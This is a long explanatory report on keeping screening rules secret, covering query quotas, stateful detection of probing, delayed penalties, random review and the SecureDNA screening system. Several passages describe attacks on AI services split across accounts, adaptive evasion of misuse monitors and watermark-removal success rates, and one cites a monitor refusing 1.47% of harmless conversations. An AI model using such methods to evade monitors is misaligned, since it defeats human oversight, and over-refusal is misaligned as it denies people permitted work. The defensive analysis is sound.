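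American tax law protects less information. Under section 6103 of the Internal Revenue Code, no law requires the government to disclose the standards it uses to select tax returns for audit, or the data behind them, if the Treasury determines that disclosure would seriously impair enforcement. In the terms of the six-part report, this protection applies to triggers and scores. A taxpayer still learns of an audit, can read the tax code, and can challenge a resulting tax bill in court.

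European data protection law, by contrast, can require companies to explain automated decisions. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Her credit score was in fact good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a post on a legal blog. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires. In 2022 Vienna's administrative court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what the company had to do in practice, and the CJEU answered three years later in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien*.

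The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used and how. The CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) adds that it could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is very close to a counterfactual explanation. Giving her the algorithm isn't enough, because most people couldn't understand it, and according to the blog post, a detailed description of every step isn't enough either.

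Wachter and colleagues argued in 2017 that the GDPR contained no binding right to an explanation of an individual decision. The ruling went further than they thought the text supported.

Under the ruling, a company that believes the information includes trade secrets or other people's personal data must give the disputed material to a data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. The CJEU also held that a country can't exclude access, as a general rule, whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The case was about commercial secrets, so it doesn't settle how a court would treat a company that withheld information to prevent evasion. The GDPR separately allows EU and national law to restrict the right of access for purposes such as preventing crime.

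These rules may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi) reported in *The Digital Omnibus* that a draft compromise among member states had dropped a plan to weaken the GDPR's article on automated decisions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026) reported that the GDPR amendments were still before the Council and the European Parliament in mid-July 2026. EDRi opposes the package, but the legislation's status is a matter of record.

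The tax rule and the credit ruling conflict less than they seem to. Taxpayers can learn what they owe from the tax code, regardless of how the government selects returns for audit, but a phone customer has no standard to meet except the company's own method. The export-control office is closer to the tax authority because its standard is also public law.

The credit ruling also covers only part of what a screener would want to hide, because it requires an explanation of how the company used personal data. For the invented office, that would mostly mean the applicant's affiliation, nationality and collaborators, and the office can disclose the verified facts among these at little risk. It might have to say more about its word list if a court treated the text of a proposal as the applicant's personal data, which is possible because EU law defines personal data broadly.

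The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, applies a similar division to documents about whole AI systems. Developers who sign its chapter on safety and security agree to give the EU's AI Office detailed reports on their most capable models. They also agree to publish summaries where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove details from a summary to keep their safety or security measures effective or to protect sensitive commercial information. The code is voluntary, but signing it is one way for developers to show that they meet their obligations under the AI Act.

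A developer is permitted to leave a detail out of a summary if it would help attackers or if it would help a competitor, but readers may be unable to tell which reason explains a given gap. The developer could fix this by marking each gap with its reason, which would reveal almost nothing about the missing text.

### How researchers publish weaknesses in screeners

Researchers who test a screener face a similar choice when they publish. They might find that a tool misses certain harmful submissions. The method that produced those submissions is optimisation guidance, and it may work on every copy of the tool.

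*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., *Science*, 2025) reported that the software DNA companies use to screen orders could not reliably detect some AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins. Before publishing, the team, led by researchers at Microsoft, told the software's makers in confidence and worked with them on repairs, which the makers then deployed. The repaired tools were much better at detecting the versions most likely to keep the original protein's function, although they still missed some.

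The published paper describes the weakness and how much the repairs helped. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit organisation, controls access to the sensitive data and code, which it divides into tiers by how much harm each could do. Researchers have to apply for access, a committee of experts considers each request, and approved applicants sign an agreement on how they will use the material.

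This is tiered access, in which readers get different levels of detail according to who they are and what they need. It let the people who could repair the software see the problem first, and it still gives other scientists a way to check the work. Its success depends on the committee being strict enough to make the restrictions effective while still letting outsiders test the claims.

In *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI*, Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva (2026) chose a delay instead. They studied watermarks, which are hidden signals that AI developers can embed in images, audio and video so that a detector can later recognise the content as AI-generated. They generated 12,000 such items and processed each in six ways that might damage the signal, giving 72,000 test samples. Their combined detector, which used watermarks together with other evidence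 of origin, recognised 99.9% of untouched items at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, but 41.3% when they used methods designed to remove watermarks. For the best single watermark, detection fell from 99.3% to 24.3%.

A court or regulator can use these figures to judge how far to trust a detector, but the figures don't show anyone how to defeat it. The two researchers notified the watermarks' designers before releasing the benchmark. They also said they would wait 90 days before publishing the settings that removed watermarks most effectively.

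Their paper isn't entirely consistent about what it withholds. The ethics statement says the most effective settings are withheld, but the reproducibility section lists the "laundering parameters" among the contents of the accompanying archive. These statements could both be true if the archive contains only weaker settings. Other groups had already published the basic removal methods, so the delay protects only the fine-tuning.

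Delaying publication is useful only if someone can fix the problem before the delay ends. The makers of DNA-screening software could update their products in that time. The designer of a watermark can improve the next version, but pictures that already carry the old one will be just as vulnerable after the delay.

DeLeeuw's approach relied more on legal terms. *BioRefusalAudit* (DeLeeuw, 2026) describes a tool that checks whether an AI model's refusals of dangerous biology requests are robust. The tool compares the model's answer with activity inside the model and scores each prompt by how much the two diverge. DeLeeuw built it over a hackathon weekend and tested it on 75 prompts, of which 23 were harmless, 30 were dual-use and 22 came close to hazardous topics.

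DeLeeuw warned that an adversary could use the scores as "prompt optimization feedback". To reduce this risk, he released the tool under a licence that prohibits harmful use and required a signed attestation for access to the 22 riskiest prompts. The attestation may deter careless users and give DeLeeuw grounds for a lawsuit, but it is weak evidence that a user is legitimate, because signing is easy and someone planning a serious crime will do it too.

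The restrictions also cover the wrong part of the project. A public dashboard displays a score for each of the 75 prompts and lets visitors sort by it. More importantly, the code is public and anyone can download the models, so an attacker could score new prompts in private, which hiding 22 old prompts does nothing to prevent. For now, the scores may be too unreliable to help anyone much. When DeLeeuw calibrated the tool on prompts with a different style of phrasing, the ranking of harmless and hazardous prompts reversed.

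Rossi and Parkin recommend tiered access for the tools that regulators use to find deceptive websites, with summaries for the public and technical details for a restricted group. They worry that companies would otherwise develop countermeasures, such as hiding the code of a cookie banner from automated scans. Their interviews suggest that this has already begun, since some businesses block visits from government internet addresses or write code that is hard for a program to read. They don't report that any regulator has tried tiered access.

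The same interviews show why a regulator can't keep everything secret. If a company appeals against a fine, outsiders must be able to examine the data and the procedure. The practitioners largely avoided this conflict between secrecy and scrutiny by using automated tools only to find leads. One said such software "can only be used as a hunch". Staff then collect evidence that can stand up in court, so the fine doesn't rest on the tool's output.

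A compliance office can make the same separation. The trigger gives an officer a reason to read the camera proposal, but the officer's decision should rest on what the cameras can do, who will use them and where. The office can disclose these reasons without mentioning the trigger. This doesn't work for a screener that blocks submissions automatically, because nobody produces reasons separate from the trigger.

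### What applicants and outsiders lose

An honest person who doesn't know what caused a decision may be unable to correct a mistake. Wachter and colleagues point out that the GDPR gives people a right to correct inaccurate data but, as they read it, doesn't require an organisation to say which data mattered most. Someone with a long record might have to check tens of thousands of entries to find the one that caused a refusal. A counterfactual would make that search unnecessary. If a lender tells an applicant that she needed an income of £45,000, and she already earns that much, she knows that her income record is wrong.

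The camera project could run into a similar error if the office confused the foreign university with a military institute of almost the same name. The applicant could spot this mistake because the message includes the name of the institution the office has on record. But the message wouldn't reveal a bad trigger. If "focal plane array" sends dozens of harmless astronomy proposals to review each year, the astronomers will notice the delays but won't know which phrase to complain about.

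Discrimination is even harder to detect from outside, but counterfactuals exposed it in an example from Wachter and colleagues. They trained a small neural network to predict students' first-year law school grades from their race, earlier grades and admission test scores, using data known to produce predictions biased against Black students. They then looked for the smallest realistic changes that would make each student's predicted grade average. For both Black students among the five examples, these included changing the student's race to white, but they never included changing a white student's race. No student could act on that advice, but it is strong evidence that the network used race.

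A counterfactual explanation describes only one way to change a decision, so one that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant. Publishing the list of inputs may not help much either. Wachter and colleagues cite a study in which relying mainly on inputs that people considered fair slightly increased the racial bias of the results. They conclude that large-scale statistics are probably a better way to find systematic bias than explanations of individual decisions.

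This weakens one objection to withholding counterfactuals from applicants. Even if every applicant received one, each would see only a single case, and they would have to pool their explanations to find a pattern. But somebody still has to collect the statistics, and when the triggers are secret, only the operator or someone it gives access to can do so.

Operators can offer human appeals, confidential audits and published error rates to make up for some of these losses.

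A human appeal helps applicants whose proposals were wrongly flagged. The second officer can see the trigger, recognise the mistake and clear the proposal without explaining what went wrong. An attacker can appeal too, but must answer questions about the project under a name the office can check, and so risks exposure to learn one more verdict. Appeals work best when applicants know about the decision and have time to wait. They don't help a bank customer who never hears about a suspicious-activity report. They also correct mistakes only for people who complain, so the office should record why each appeal succeeded. If ten astronomers successfully appeal over the same term, for example, the office has good reason to reconsider it.

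A confidential audit can find errors that nobody complains about. The credit ruling is a legal model for this, since under it disputed material goes to an authority or court independent of the company. Whether such a body can use the material well depends on its staff. Rossi and Parkin found that some regulators have their own technical teams while others rely on outside help. They also found that all of them must choose a few cases from a vast number, and one practitioner said that the agency couldn't fine 30,000 businesses "even in 100 years".

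An audit can also test the wrong thing. The official evaluations of the Rapiscan airport scanner, for example, apparently didn't cover attackers who adapt. An audit contract should therefore require the auditor both to try to evade the screener and to check how it treats honest applicants. Because outsiders can't repeat a confidential audit, the contract should also let the auditor publish unfavourable conclusions without the operator's approval.

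Published error rates let outsiders check the overall result without showing attackers which words trigger escalation. The office could report how many proposals it escalated, how many of those an officer cleared without changes, and how these figures differ between groups of applicants.

For a small office, though, such figures may be too uncertain to reveal bias. Suppose the tool wrongly escalates 10% of harmless proposals from one group and 20% from another. With 50 harmless proposals from each group, it would raise on average 5 false alarms for the first and 10 for the second. The gap between the two rates typically varies by about 7 percentage points by chance, so a gap of 10 points could easily be luck. With 200 from each group, the chance variation falls to about 3.5 points, and the same gap would be hard to dismiss. An office that handles a few dozen sensitive proposals a year would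 have to combine several years' figures or share them with other universities that use the same tool.

Misses are harder to count than false alarms because the office usually never finds out that it has cleared a prohibited project. Since its ordinary records can't provide a miss rate, it would need to test the tool on proposals for which it already knows the right answer. From an overall miss rate of, say, 12%, a funder could judge how much to rely on the tool. But if the office also reported that the tool missed 60% of the test proposals that avoided standard terminology, attackers would learn how to evade it. The office could publish the overall rate immediately and give the breakdown to its auditor, then release the details once it has repaired the weakness.

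## Quotas, detection, delay and random checks

Applicants learn whether their proposals cleared even when the compliance office puts little in its reports, and an attacker can collect those verdicts. An operator that must give verdicts can limit how many each person gets, look for submissions that resemble probing, delay its response to suspected probers, and make some decisions at random.

### Query quotas

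Mapping the office's five triggers takes at least 43 verdicts. If the office screens at most five proposals a month for each applicant, an attacker has no more than 40 verdicts after eight months and has to wait for the ninth to reach 43. People who share their results get there sooner:

| Identities sharing results | Verdicts per month | Months needed to reach 43 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 9 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 |
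| 5 | 25 | 2 |
| 10 | 50 | 1 |

Ten colluding identities therefore make the quota ineffective. Even an attacker with one identity might find the term behind a particular escalation in a month, using the five verdicts the quota allows. A quota of two verdicts a month would extend that search to three months, but it would inconvenience many more honest applicants.

A limit of five would rarely hinder a researcher who applies for two grants a year, but it would hinder an administrator who submits proposals for thirty researchers, or someone who finds several mistakes the day before a deadline. The office could count proposals by lead researcher instead of by who uploads them, and let applicants ask an officer for an extra screening. An attacker could ask too, but would have to explain the request to the officer.

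A quota limits an attacker only if the identity check makes extra identities hard to get. A university can tie each applicant to a payroll record, so an attacker who wants ten identities has to recruit nine colleagues. A website that asks only for an email address can't enforce a quota, since anyone can open ten accounts. Charging a fee or requiring a phone number makes each extra account harder to get. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about AI services in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*. They concluded that once attackers can retry, a defence that looks for patterns across requests needs additional measures, such as linking identities reliably or making new ones harder to get.

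A screener that people download and run themselves has no effective quota, because its maker never sees the submissions. To enforce a quota, the operator has to keep the screener on its own server, so honest users must send their confidential work to the operator.

### Detecting runs of similar submissions

Someone trying to find what in a proposal triggers the screening tool will probably send several slightly different versions. An operator that stores submissions can look for these similar versions even if none looks suspicious on its own. Researchers call this stateful detection because the system keeps a record, or "state", of past submissions.

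They developed it to protect image classifiers from attackers who repeatedly adjust a picture, checking the answer each time, until the classifier mislabels it.

Chen, Carlini and Wagner presented an early detector in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019). A neural network converts each image that an account submits into a list of 256 numbers, which the detector stores. Similar images get similar lists, even if one is slightly rotated or brighter. For each new image, the detector finds the 50 most similar earlier ones from the same account and averages their distances from it. If the average falls below a threshold, the operator cancels the account. Chen and colleagues set the threshold to flag 0.1% of ordinary images.

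Chen and colleagues assumed that each new account would cost the attacker something, and measured success by how many accounts an attack used up. Two existing attacks always succeeded in the end, but one triggered an average of 288 detections over 14,720 queries, and the other 6,377 over 325,200. The most effective of the attacks they adapted to their detector still triggered 97 detections.

Both existing attacks triggered about one detection for every 51 queries. The detector can't detect attacks any faster, because it needs 50 earlier images for comparison and clears its record after each detection. That is quick enough against an attack that needs thousands of queries, but in the compliance office an attacker might map every trigger in 43 queries.

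*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) describes a detector that can respond to the second query. It rounds an image's pixel values so that tiny changes disappear, then applies a one-way hash function to short, overlapping runs of pixels. This turns each run into a number that nobody can practically convert back. The operator includes a secret random value, called a salt, in the calculation so that attackers can't compute the numbers themselves. The detector keeps 50 of these numbers as the image's fingerprint and flags the image if more than 25 match the fingerprint of any earlier image, from any account.

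Li and colleagues tested Blacklight on four image classifiers. It detected every run of five attacks and flagged less than 0.1% of ordinary images. On average, detection took two to seven queries for four of the attacks and 19 to 48 for the slowest. Li and colleagues rejected flagged queries instead of banning accounts, arguing that a determined attacker would continue from another account and that bans make false alarms worse for honest users. With rejection in place, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. In the same comparison, Chen and colleagues' detector flagged less than 2% of attack queries, and between 78% and 100% of persistent attackers succeeded against it.

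These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) found both detectors, and two others like them, highly vulnerable to attackers who adapt. Such detectors can also work poorly outside the field they were designed for. *MalProtect* (2023) reports that attackers who tested malware against a classifier got past earlier detectors more than 60% of the time in most cases, but got past a detector built for malware at most about 18% of the time. The makers of the malware detector ran that comparison themselves, but it is still a reason not to assume that results on images will hold for research proposals.

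### Honest applicants who revise their drafts

Honest people also submit near-duplicates when they correct a budget, answer an officer's question, or reuse last year's description of their methods. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) criticises detectors that compare submissions one pair at a time because harmless submissions can be unexpectedly similar.

Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, tested Blacklight on runs of 50 similar but harmless images, such as successive stills from a camera. With its recommended settings, Blacklight flagged every run. Retuning it avoided the false alarms but cut the share of attack queries it detected from 97% to 67% on one set of images and from 91% to 54% on another.

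Their own detector adds a test of how the classifier's confidence changes over a run of similar images. An attacker chooses each image in response to the last answer, so the confidence tends to follow a trend, which it doesn't with camera stills. The detector found almost all attack queries, with average false-alarm rates of 0% and 6% on the two sets of images.

The second test may not help a compliance office, because an honest applicant who rewrites an escalated proposal is also responding to the last answer. Telling this applicant from an attacker requires judging whether the project has changed or only its description, and an officer can do that better than a similarity score can.

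Suppose 200 people apply in a year, 60 honest applicants resubmit a revised draft, and one other person is probing the tool. A tool that flags every near-duplicate will flag 61 people, only one of whom is probing. If it waits for a fifth near-duplicate, it will flag far fewer honest applicants, but by then the attacker may have almost enough information to identify the trigger. The office therefore needs a response that does little harm to honest applicants who are flagged.

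The tool can send every near-duplicate of an escalated proposal to the officer who read the original, whether or not the new draft still contains a trigger. Removing a word would then not change the verdict, so the attacker would learn nothing from it. An honest applicant who deletes a harmless footnote would still have to wait for the officer, but the officer would already know the project. The method fails if the attacker changes the draft so much that the tool can't match it to the original. It also does little against someone who works out the whole list of triggers by submitting unrelated proposals.

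The office would have to keep its records for a long time. Li and colleagues considered an attacker who waits for Blacklight to delete its fingerprints after each detection. With daily resets, the fastest attack would take about three years. But at the office, an attacker who needs only five verdicts and sends one draft after each daily reset would finish in five days. Keeping records for a year would prevent that, but the office would hold a large store of unpublished research ideas. Chen and colleagues noted that keeping queries longer than necessary creates a privacy risk. Storing fingerprints instead of full text would reduce that risk.

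### Detection across accounts

A detector that examines each account separately can't reveal that ten people are testing versions of the same proposal. Recent research on this problem mostly concerns AI services, where an attacker can split a harmful task into innocent-looking requests and send them from different accounts.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that groups related requests across all accounts and has a language model review the suspicious groups. In simulated traffic with 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, it caught 65.8% of attack campaigns while refusing something in 1.47% of harmless conversations. A monitor that judged one conversation at a time caught 55% at the same false-alarm rate. With only ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the grouping monitor caught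 81% to 87% and the single-conversation monitor caught 75%, at similar false-alarm rates. Brown and colleagues say the advantage narrows when the volume of harmless traffic becomes very large.

Even a false-alarm rate of 1.47% can affect many people. At that rate, about 400 of 27,200 harmless conversations include a refusal, which is more than the 272 harmful conversations mixed in with them.

Six testers then spent two months attacking the monitor. It caught some simpler attacks it hadn't been designed for, because the testers reused variants of the same attack under different user names. Other evaluations also favour monitors that see more than one message. On all nine models tested in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), a monitor with the accumulated history did better than one that saw only the current message, although the data was synthetic. *Benchmarking Misuse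 Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) found that a monitor of this kind reduced misuse but that attackers could still often defeat it.

### Delaying the response

An attacker can learn from a penalty as well as from a verdict. If the office suspends an applicant minutes after a fourth draft arrives, the applicant can guess that the fourth draft looked suspicious. If the office waits until the end of the month and suspends several people at once, none of them can easily tell which draft led to their suspension.

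Combining responses also reduces how much they reveal. Five separate verdicts of "cleared" or "escalated" carry up to five bits, but a single response to all five, such as a suspension or no suspension, carries at most one. At that rate the attacker would need 43 months to map the triggers instead of nine. But honest applicants need a verdict on each proposal, so the office can use this method for penalties but not for ordinary decisions.

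Chen and colleagues calculated how delaying account cancellations would help protect their image detector, which uses a secret measure of similarity. Cancelling an account reveals something about that measure, because the attacker sees which query came just before the cancellation. If an account can make about a million queries and the operator may cancel it after any of them, the timing could reveal up to 20 bits. If the operator cancels accounts only after 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to about a million queries, there are 21 possible moments, and the timing reveals at most 4.4 bits. But an attacker might then get twice as many queries from each account and need half as many accounts. Chen and colleagues also considered a schedule with smaller gaps, which would let the timing reveal up to 6.7 bits but give the attacker at most 10% more queries. Their best attack would then need about 88 accounts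 instead of 97.

Some online games delay penalties for cheating. Valve Anti-Cheat, run by the American games company Valve, looks for cheating software on players' computers. According to Valve Developer Community's *Valve Anti-Cheat*, Valve has held back bans to catch as many cheaters as possible. It also keeps its list of detected programs secret, on the grounds that publishing it would only benefit the people who make cheats. An instant ban would make it easy for cheaters to work out what had exposed them, according to the esports site Blix.gg.

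Valve often bans accounts in large batches, which players call waves. PC Gamer's *More than 11,000 CS:GO and Dota 2 cheaters ate the banhammer today* reported on one such wave and noted that Valve rarely explains them. A large cheat seller indirectly acknowledged that its software wasn't working properly. That suggests the wave disrupted its business, but it doesn't show that immediate bans would have worked less well.

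Cheaters keep playing during the delay. Someone who cheats in three ten-player matches a day will affect 84 matches in four weeks, with nine other players in each. Players have criticised Valve for taking weeks or months to act. Valve can reasonably accept these spoiled matches if the delay helps it catch many more cheaters, because they do little lasting harm. A DNA company has to stop a dangerous order immediately, because closing the customer's account a month after delivery wouldn't undo the harm. It can delay only its action against the account. This hides much less than a delay does in a game, because the customer can infer the screening result when the order doesn't arrive.

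Batches can also multiply mistakes. Valve's system once wrongly banned players of *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2* because Steam, Valve's games platform, had updated some of the game's files after the game loaded them. In January 2026, many *Counter-Strike 2* players said they had been unfairly banned in a new wave. PCGamesN's *Sizable VAC ban wave hits supposedly innocent CS2 players* reported that one had helped create a map for the game and lost his account while playing on it. Valve hadn't confirmed any error when the article appeared. Innocent players have trouble proving a mistake because Valve won't disclose which program its system detected. An operator that delays penalties should use the time to check the evidence against each account.

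### Random review and random clearance

In random review, the office sends some otherwise cleared proposals, say 2%, to an officer at random, which adds checks without removing any. In random clearance, the office would let through some proposals that contain a trigger. It might do this deliberately to confuse attackers, or by accident if a backlog means it reads only some of its alerts.

The difference appears over repeated attempts. In the table, the attacker facing random review knows how to avoid every trigger, while the attacker facing random clearance keeps resubmitting a proposal that contains a trigger.

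| Prohibited submissions | Chance of at least one review, if 2% are random | Chance of at least one clearance, if the tool clears 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10% |
| 7 | 13% | 52% |
| 35 | 51% | 97% |

Under random review, each further attempt adds to the attacker's risk. Under random clearance, it is another chance to succeed.

Random review misses most single attempts and barely slows mapping. At a rate of 2%, attackers can't be sure whether an escalation was random, which raises the minimum number of verdicts they need from 43 to about 47. Even that small benefit disappears if the office tells applicants which reviews are random. The office shouldn't tell a randomly chosen applicant that the proposal looked sensitive, because that would be false. It could instead tell everyone that it reviews some proposals because of their content and others at random.

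The reviews also help the office estimate how many prohibited proposals its tool misses. If the tool clears 1,000 proposals a year, reviewing 2% of them gives 20 extra reviews. Finding nothing wrong in those 20 is weak evidence that the tool misses few. If 14% of cleared proposals were prohibited, the office would have about a 5% chance of finding none, even if its officers made no mistakes. After five years and 100 clean reviews, that 14% falls to 3%. The reviews delay about 20 honest applicants a year for reasons unrelated to their projects, but the burden is at least fairly distributed, since every cleared proposal has the same chance of selection.

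### Changing the triggers

An operator can also change its triggers regularly so that what an attacker has learned goes out of date. Li and colleagues do something similar in Blacklight, where the operator replaces a secret salt whenever it deletes the old fingerprints. Replacing the salt doesn't affect honest users, because the detector still treats the same kinds of images as similar, but changing a list of words does, because it changes which proposals the office escalates.

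Rotating the terms that an office watches is a form of random clearance. Suppose 20 terms deserve attention, and the office watches five of them at a time, choosing a new five at random each month. A map of the triggers is useful for only a month, but 15 of the 20 terms are unwatched at any time, so a prohibited proposal that contains one of the 20 has a 75% chance of clearing in any given month. If the office escalates it in May, the attacker can try again in June.

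It would be safer to keep the original five triggers permanently and add a changing set of five from another 50 terms. Identifying the extra five takes at least 22 verdicts. One attacker limited to five verdicts a month would need until the fifth month, by which time the set would have changed four times. But ten colluding identities could collect 50 verdicts in the first month, and an attacker's list of the permanent triggers would never go out of date. The extra terms would also create more false alarms for officers to clear.

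Rotation makes the office less consistent. If two colleagues submit the same project in May and June, one might clear in seconds while the other waits two weeks. The final decisions should still agree, because the officer applies the same law in both months. An auditor would need a record of which list the office used each day, since a difference between two groups of applicants might be due only to when they applied. The office could screen revised drafts against the list it used for the first version, which would be fairer to someone correcting a mistake but would also give an attacker a fixed list to probe.

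## SecureDNA and its hidden hazard list

SecureDNA is a free screening system for companies that make DNA to order. It keeps a permanent list of hazards and a regularly changing set of variants, limits how many checks each company can run, and monitors for unusual use. Much of its code is public, and outside researchers have audited it. An international team of life scientists, cryptographers and policy analysts started the project in 2019 to screen every order, "ideally without disclosing what we're looking for", according to the MIT Media Lab.

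### Why both the order and the list are private

DNA is a string built from four chemical letters, called nucleotides. Companies will make DNA with almost any sequence a customer requests, which helps researchers develop vaccines and cancer treatments. But people can also use synthetic DNA to build a virus. Microbiologists made poliovirus this way in 2002 for $300,000, and the same materials would now cost less than $1,000, according to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. IFP knows of no case of anyone using synthetic DNA to make a bioweapon.

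Most screening tools compare an order with both hazardous and harmless sequences and estimate which it resembles more. An expert then has to review the unclear cases. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2026) describes SecureDNA, which was designed to need no expert review and to run on benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in a customer's own laboratory.

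They also wanted to keep both customers' orders and the hazard list secret. An order may reveal a new drug or another trade secret, so the customer doesn't want an outside screening service to read it. Someone who knew exactly what was on the hazard list could look for a dangerous sequence that wasn't on it. The list might also reveal newly discovered hazards that few people know about. An early proposal for such a system, *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, suggested that even the experts who added sequences to the list shouldn't know what the others had added.

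### What the list contains

SecureDNA cuts each controlled sequence into short overlapping pieces, called windows. One window covers letters 1 to 30, the next covers letters 2 to 31, and so on. SecureDNA also uses windows of 42 letters and, for proteins, 20 amino acids. It cuts up each order the same way, so an order of 1,000 letters contains 971 windows of 30 letters. A single match with the list raises an alert.

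For some windows, the system adds up to 10 million variants, which are altered versions that would probably still work. It then removes every window that also appears in a known harmless sequence. If β is the set of controlled windows, β′ the set of variants and α the set of windows found in harmless sequences, the list is:

(β ∪ β′) \ α

The last step prevents many false alarms. Harmless organisms share some of their DNA with dangerous ones, so a match with a shared window would be weak evidence of what a customer was making. Baum and colleagues found that nearly all the controlled viruses they analysed still had thousands of windows of their own.

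### Comparing sequences without reading them

If the DNA company and SecureDNA each applied a one-way hash function to their windows, as Blacklight does to pieces of an image, and compared the results, anyone who obtained the hashed list could find the window behind each entry. There are only 4³⁰, or about 1.15 × 10¹⁸, possible windows of 30 letters, and 1,000 computers that each hashed 10 billion windows a second could hash all of them in about 32 hours.

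SecureDNA therefore includes a secret key in the calculation, so nobody can compute the hashes without it. Computers called keyservers, separate from both the company and the database that stores the hashed list, hold the key and help compute each hash. With the key, the company could test as many guesses about the list as it liked, and the database could decode customers' orders.

The company first disguises, or "blinds", each window, so the keyservers don't need to see the order. As a toy example, suppose a window corresponds to the number 7. The company picks a random number, 3, and sends 7³ = 343. The keyserver's secret key is 2, so it returns 343² = 117,649. The company takes the cube root to undo its blinding and gets 49, which is 7². It now has the keyed hash without having seen the key, and the keyserver has received only 343. With numbers this small, each side could easily work out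 the other's secret. SecureDNA uses elliptic curves, a kind of arithmetic in which nobody knows a practical way to do so with today's computers.

The company sends the keyed hashes to the database, which checks whether any of them are on its hashed list.

| Party | What it receives | What it can learn |
|---|---|---|
| DNA company | The order and the verdict | Whether the order matches the list |
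| Keyservers | Blinded windows | How many windows the company is checking |
| Database | Keyed hashes | The order's length, which entries match, and possibly whether two orders share a sequence |

If one keyserver held the whole key, anyone who stole it could start decoding the list. SecureDNA divides the key among five servers, any three of which can process a request, so the system still works if two fail. The method, called Shamir secret sharing, can be illustrated with a parabola. It takes three points to determine a parabola, because infinitely many parabolas pass through any two. If the key is the height at which the parabola crosses the vertical axis and each server holds one point, three servers can determine the key together, but two points reveal nothing about it. In practice, each server sends a partial answer to the DNA company, which combines the answers without learning the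 key.

### The query cap and the changing variants

The keyservers can limit how quickly anyone tests guesses, because hashing requires them. SecureDNA counts the sequences each company checked in the previous 24 hours and compares the total with that company's limit. The designers wanted limits that match plausible speeds for making DNA. An honest company would rarely reach its limit, because it has no reason to screen more DNA than it can make.

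An attacker who could check 10 billion windows a year would need about 115 million years to try every possible window of 30 letters. The present servers can screen more than 4 trillion letters a year in total, and an attacker who used all of that capacity would still need about 288,000 years.

Both figures assume that the attacker guesses blindly. Someone who starts with a published virus has far fewer windows to check. The virus that causes COVID-19, for example, has about 30,000 letters and so about 30,000 windows. No practical cap could stop a company from checking that many, since an ordinary large order contains as many. The attacker would mostly learn that a well-known virus is on the list, which is easy to guess anyway. The cap better protects entries that an attacker couldn't guess from published research.

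The variants need further protection because anyone can start from a published virus and consider possible alterations. SecureDNA periodically chooses a new set of variants and hashes the whole list again with a new key, which makes an attacker's knowledge of the old variants outdated. The controlled sequences stay on the list, so the change doesn't interrupt screening for known viruses, whereas rotating the compliance office's triggers would leave some known risks unchecked for a month.

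A hypothetical calculation shows why the list can leave out many variants. Suppose someone alters a virus in 100 places, and the list has a 5% chance of containing each alteration. If those chances are independent, the probability that none matches is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. This result holds only if the person doesn't know which alterations are listed. Real chances would also depend on one another and on which changes a virus can survive, so the figure doesn't measure SecureDNA's performance.

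### What a customer still learns

Encryption can hide the rest of the hazard list from a customer, but the customer still has to learn whether the company will make the order. Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues list this among the system's inherent limitations in their audit, *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*. SecureDNA is therefore still an oracle for each customer's own order, and the other defences can only slow the collection of its answers and make them go out of date sooner.

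When the audited version of SecureDNA denied an order, it also identified the matching sequence, named the pathogen it came from, and explained why that pathogen was dangerous. The auditors consider this information potentially dangerous, especially for new hazards. SecureDNA's developers replied that companies and customers demand it and that the system treats new hazards differently. Revealing these details is reasonable for a famous virus, because a customer who ordered part of it usually knows what it is, but it is harder to justify for any entry whose presence on the list is secret.

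Researchers sometimes need controlled DNA, for example to develop a vaccine. They can ask their institution's biosafety officer for an exemption, which works only with a physical security key or a one-time code. When someone uses an exemption, the system notifies the head of the laboratory, the biosafety officer and the institution's legal contact. The exemption is verified metadata, so an attacker can't gain access just by typing in a plausible purpose.

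SecureDNA also records which listed windows it has found and which company submitted them, but not which customer placed the order. Companies that screen separately can't tell when someone has divided an order among them. In one test, 36 of 38 companies shipped fragments that together would have been enough to make the 1918 influenza virus. A shared record could reveal a divided order and let the remaining companies stop their parts of it, but only if most companies used the same system.

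### The test on real orders

Baum and colleagues tested SecureDNA on anonymised orders from companies in the United States, Europe and China. The orders contained more than 150,000 genes and shorter strands, totalling over 67 million letters. About 6 million of those letters were for storing data in DNA, and the rest for biological research.

The system flagged 0.57% of the sequences and would have denied another 0.27% unless the customer had an exemption. The denials break down as follows:

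| Reason for denial | Share of all sequences |
|---|---|
| Unique to a controlled or potential pandemic virus | 0.207% |
| A toxin, or a gene that could make a harmless microbe dangerous | 0.046% |
| False alarm | 0.019% |

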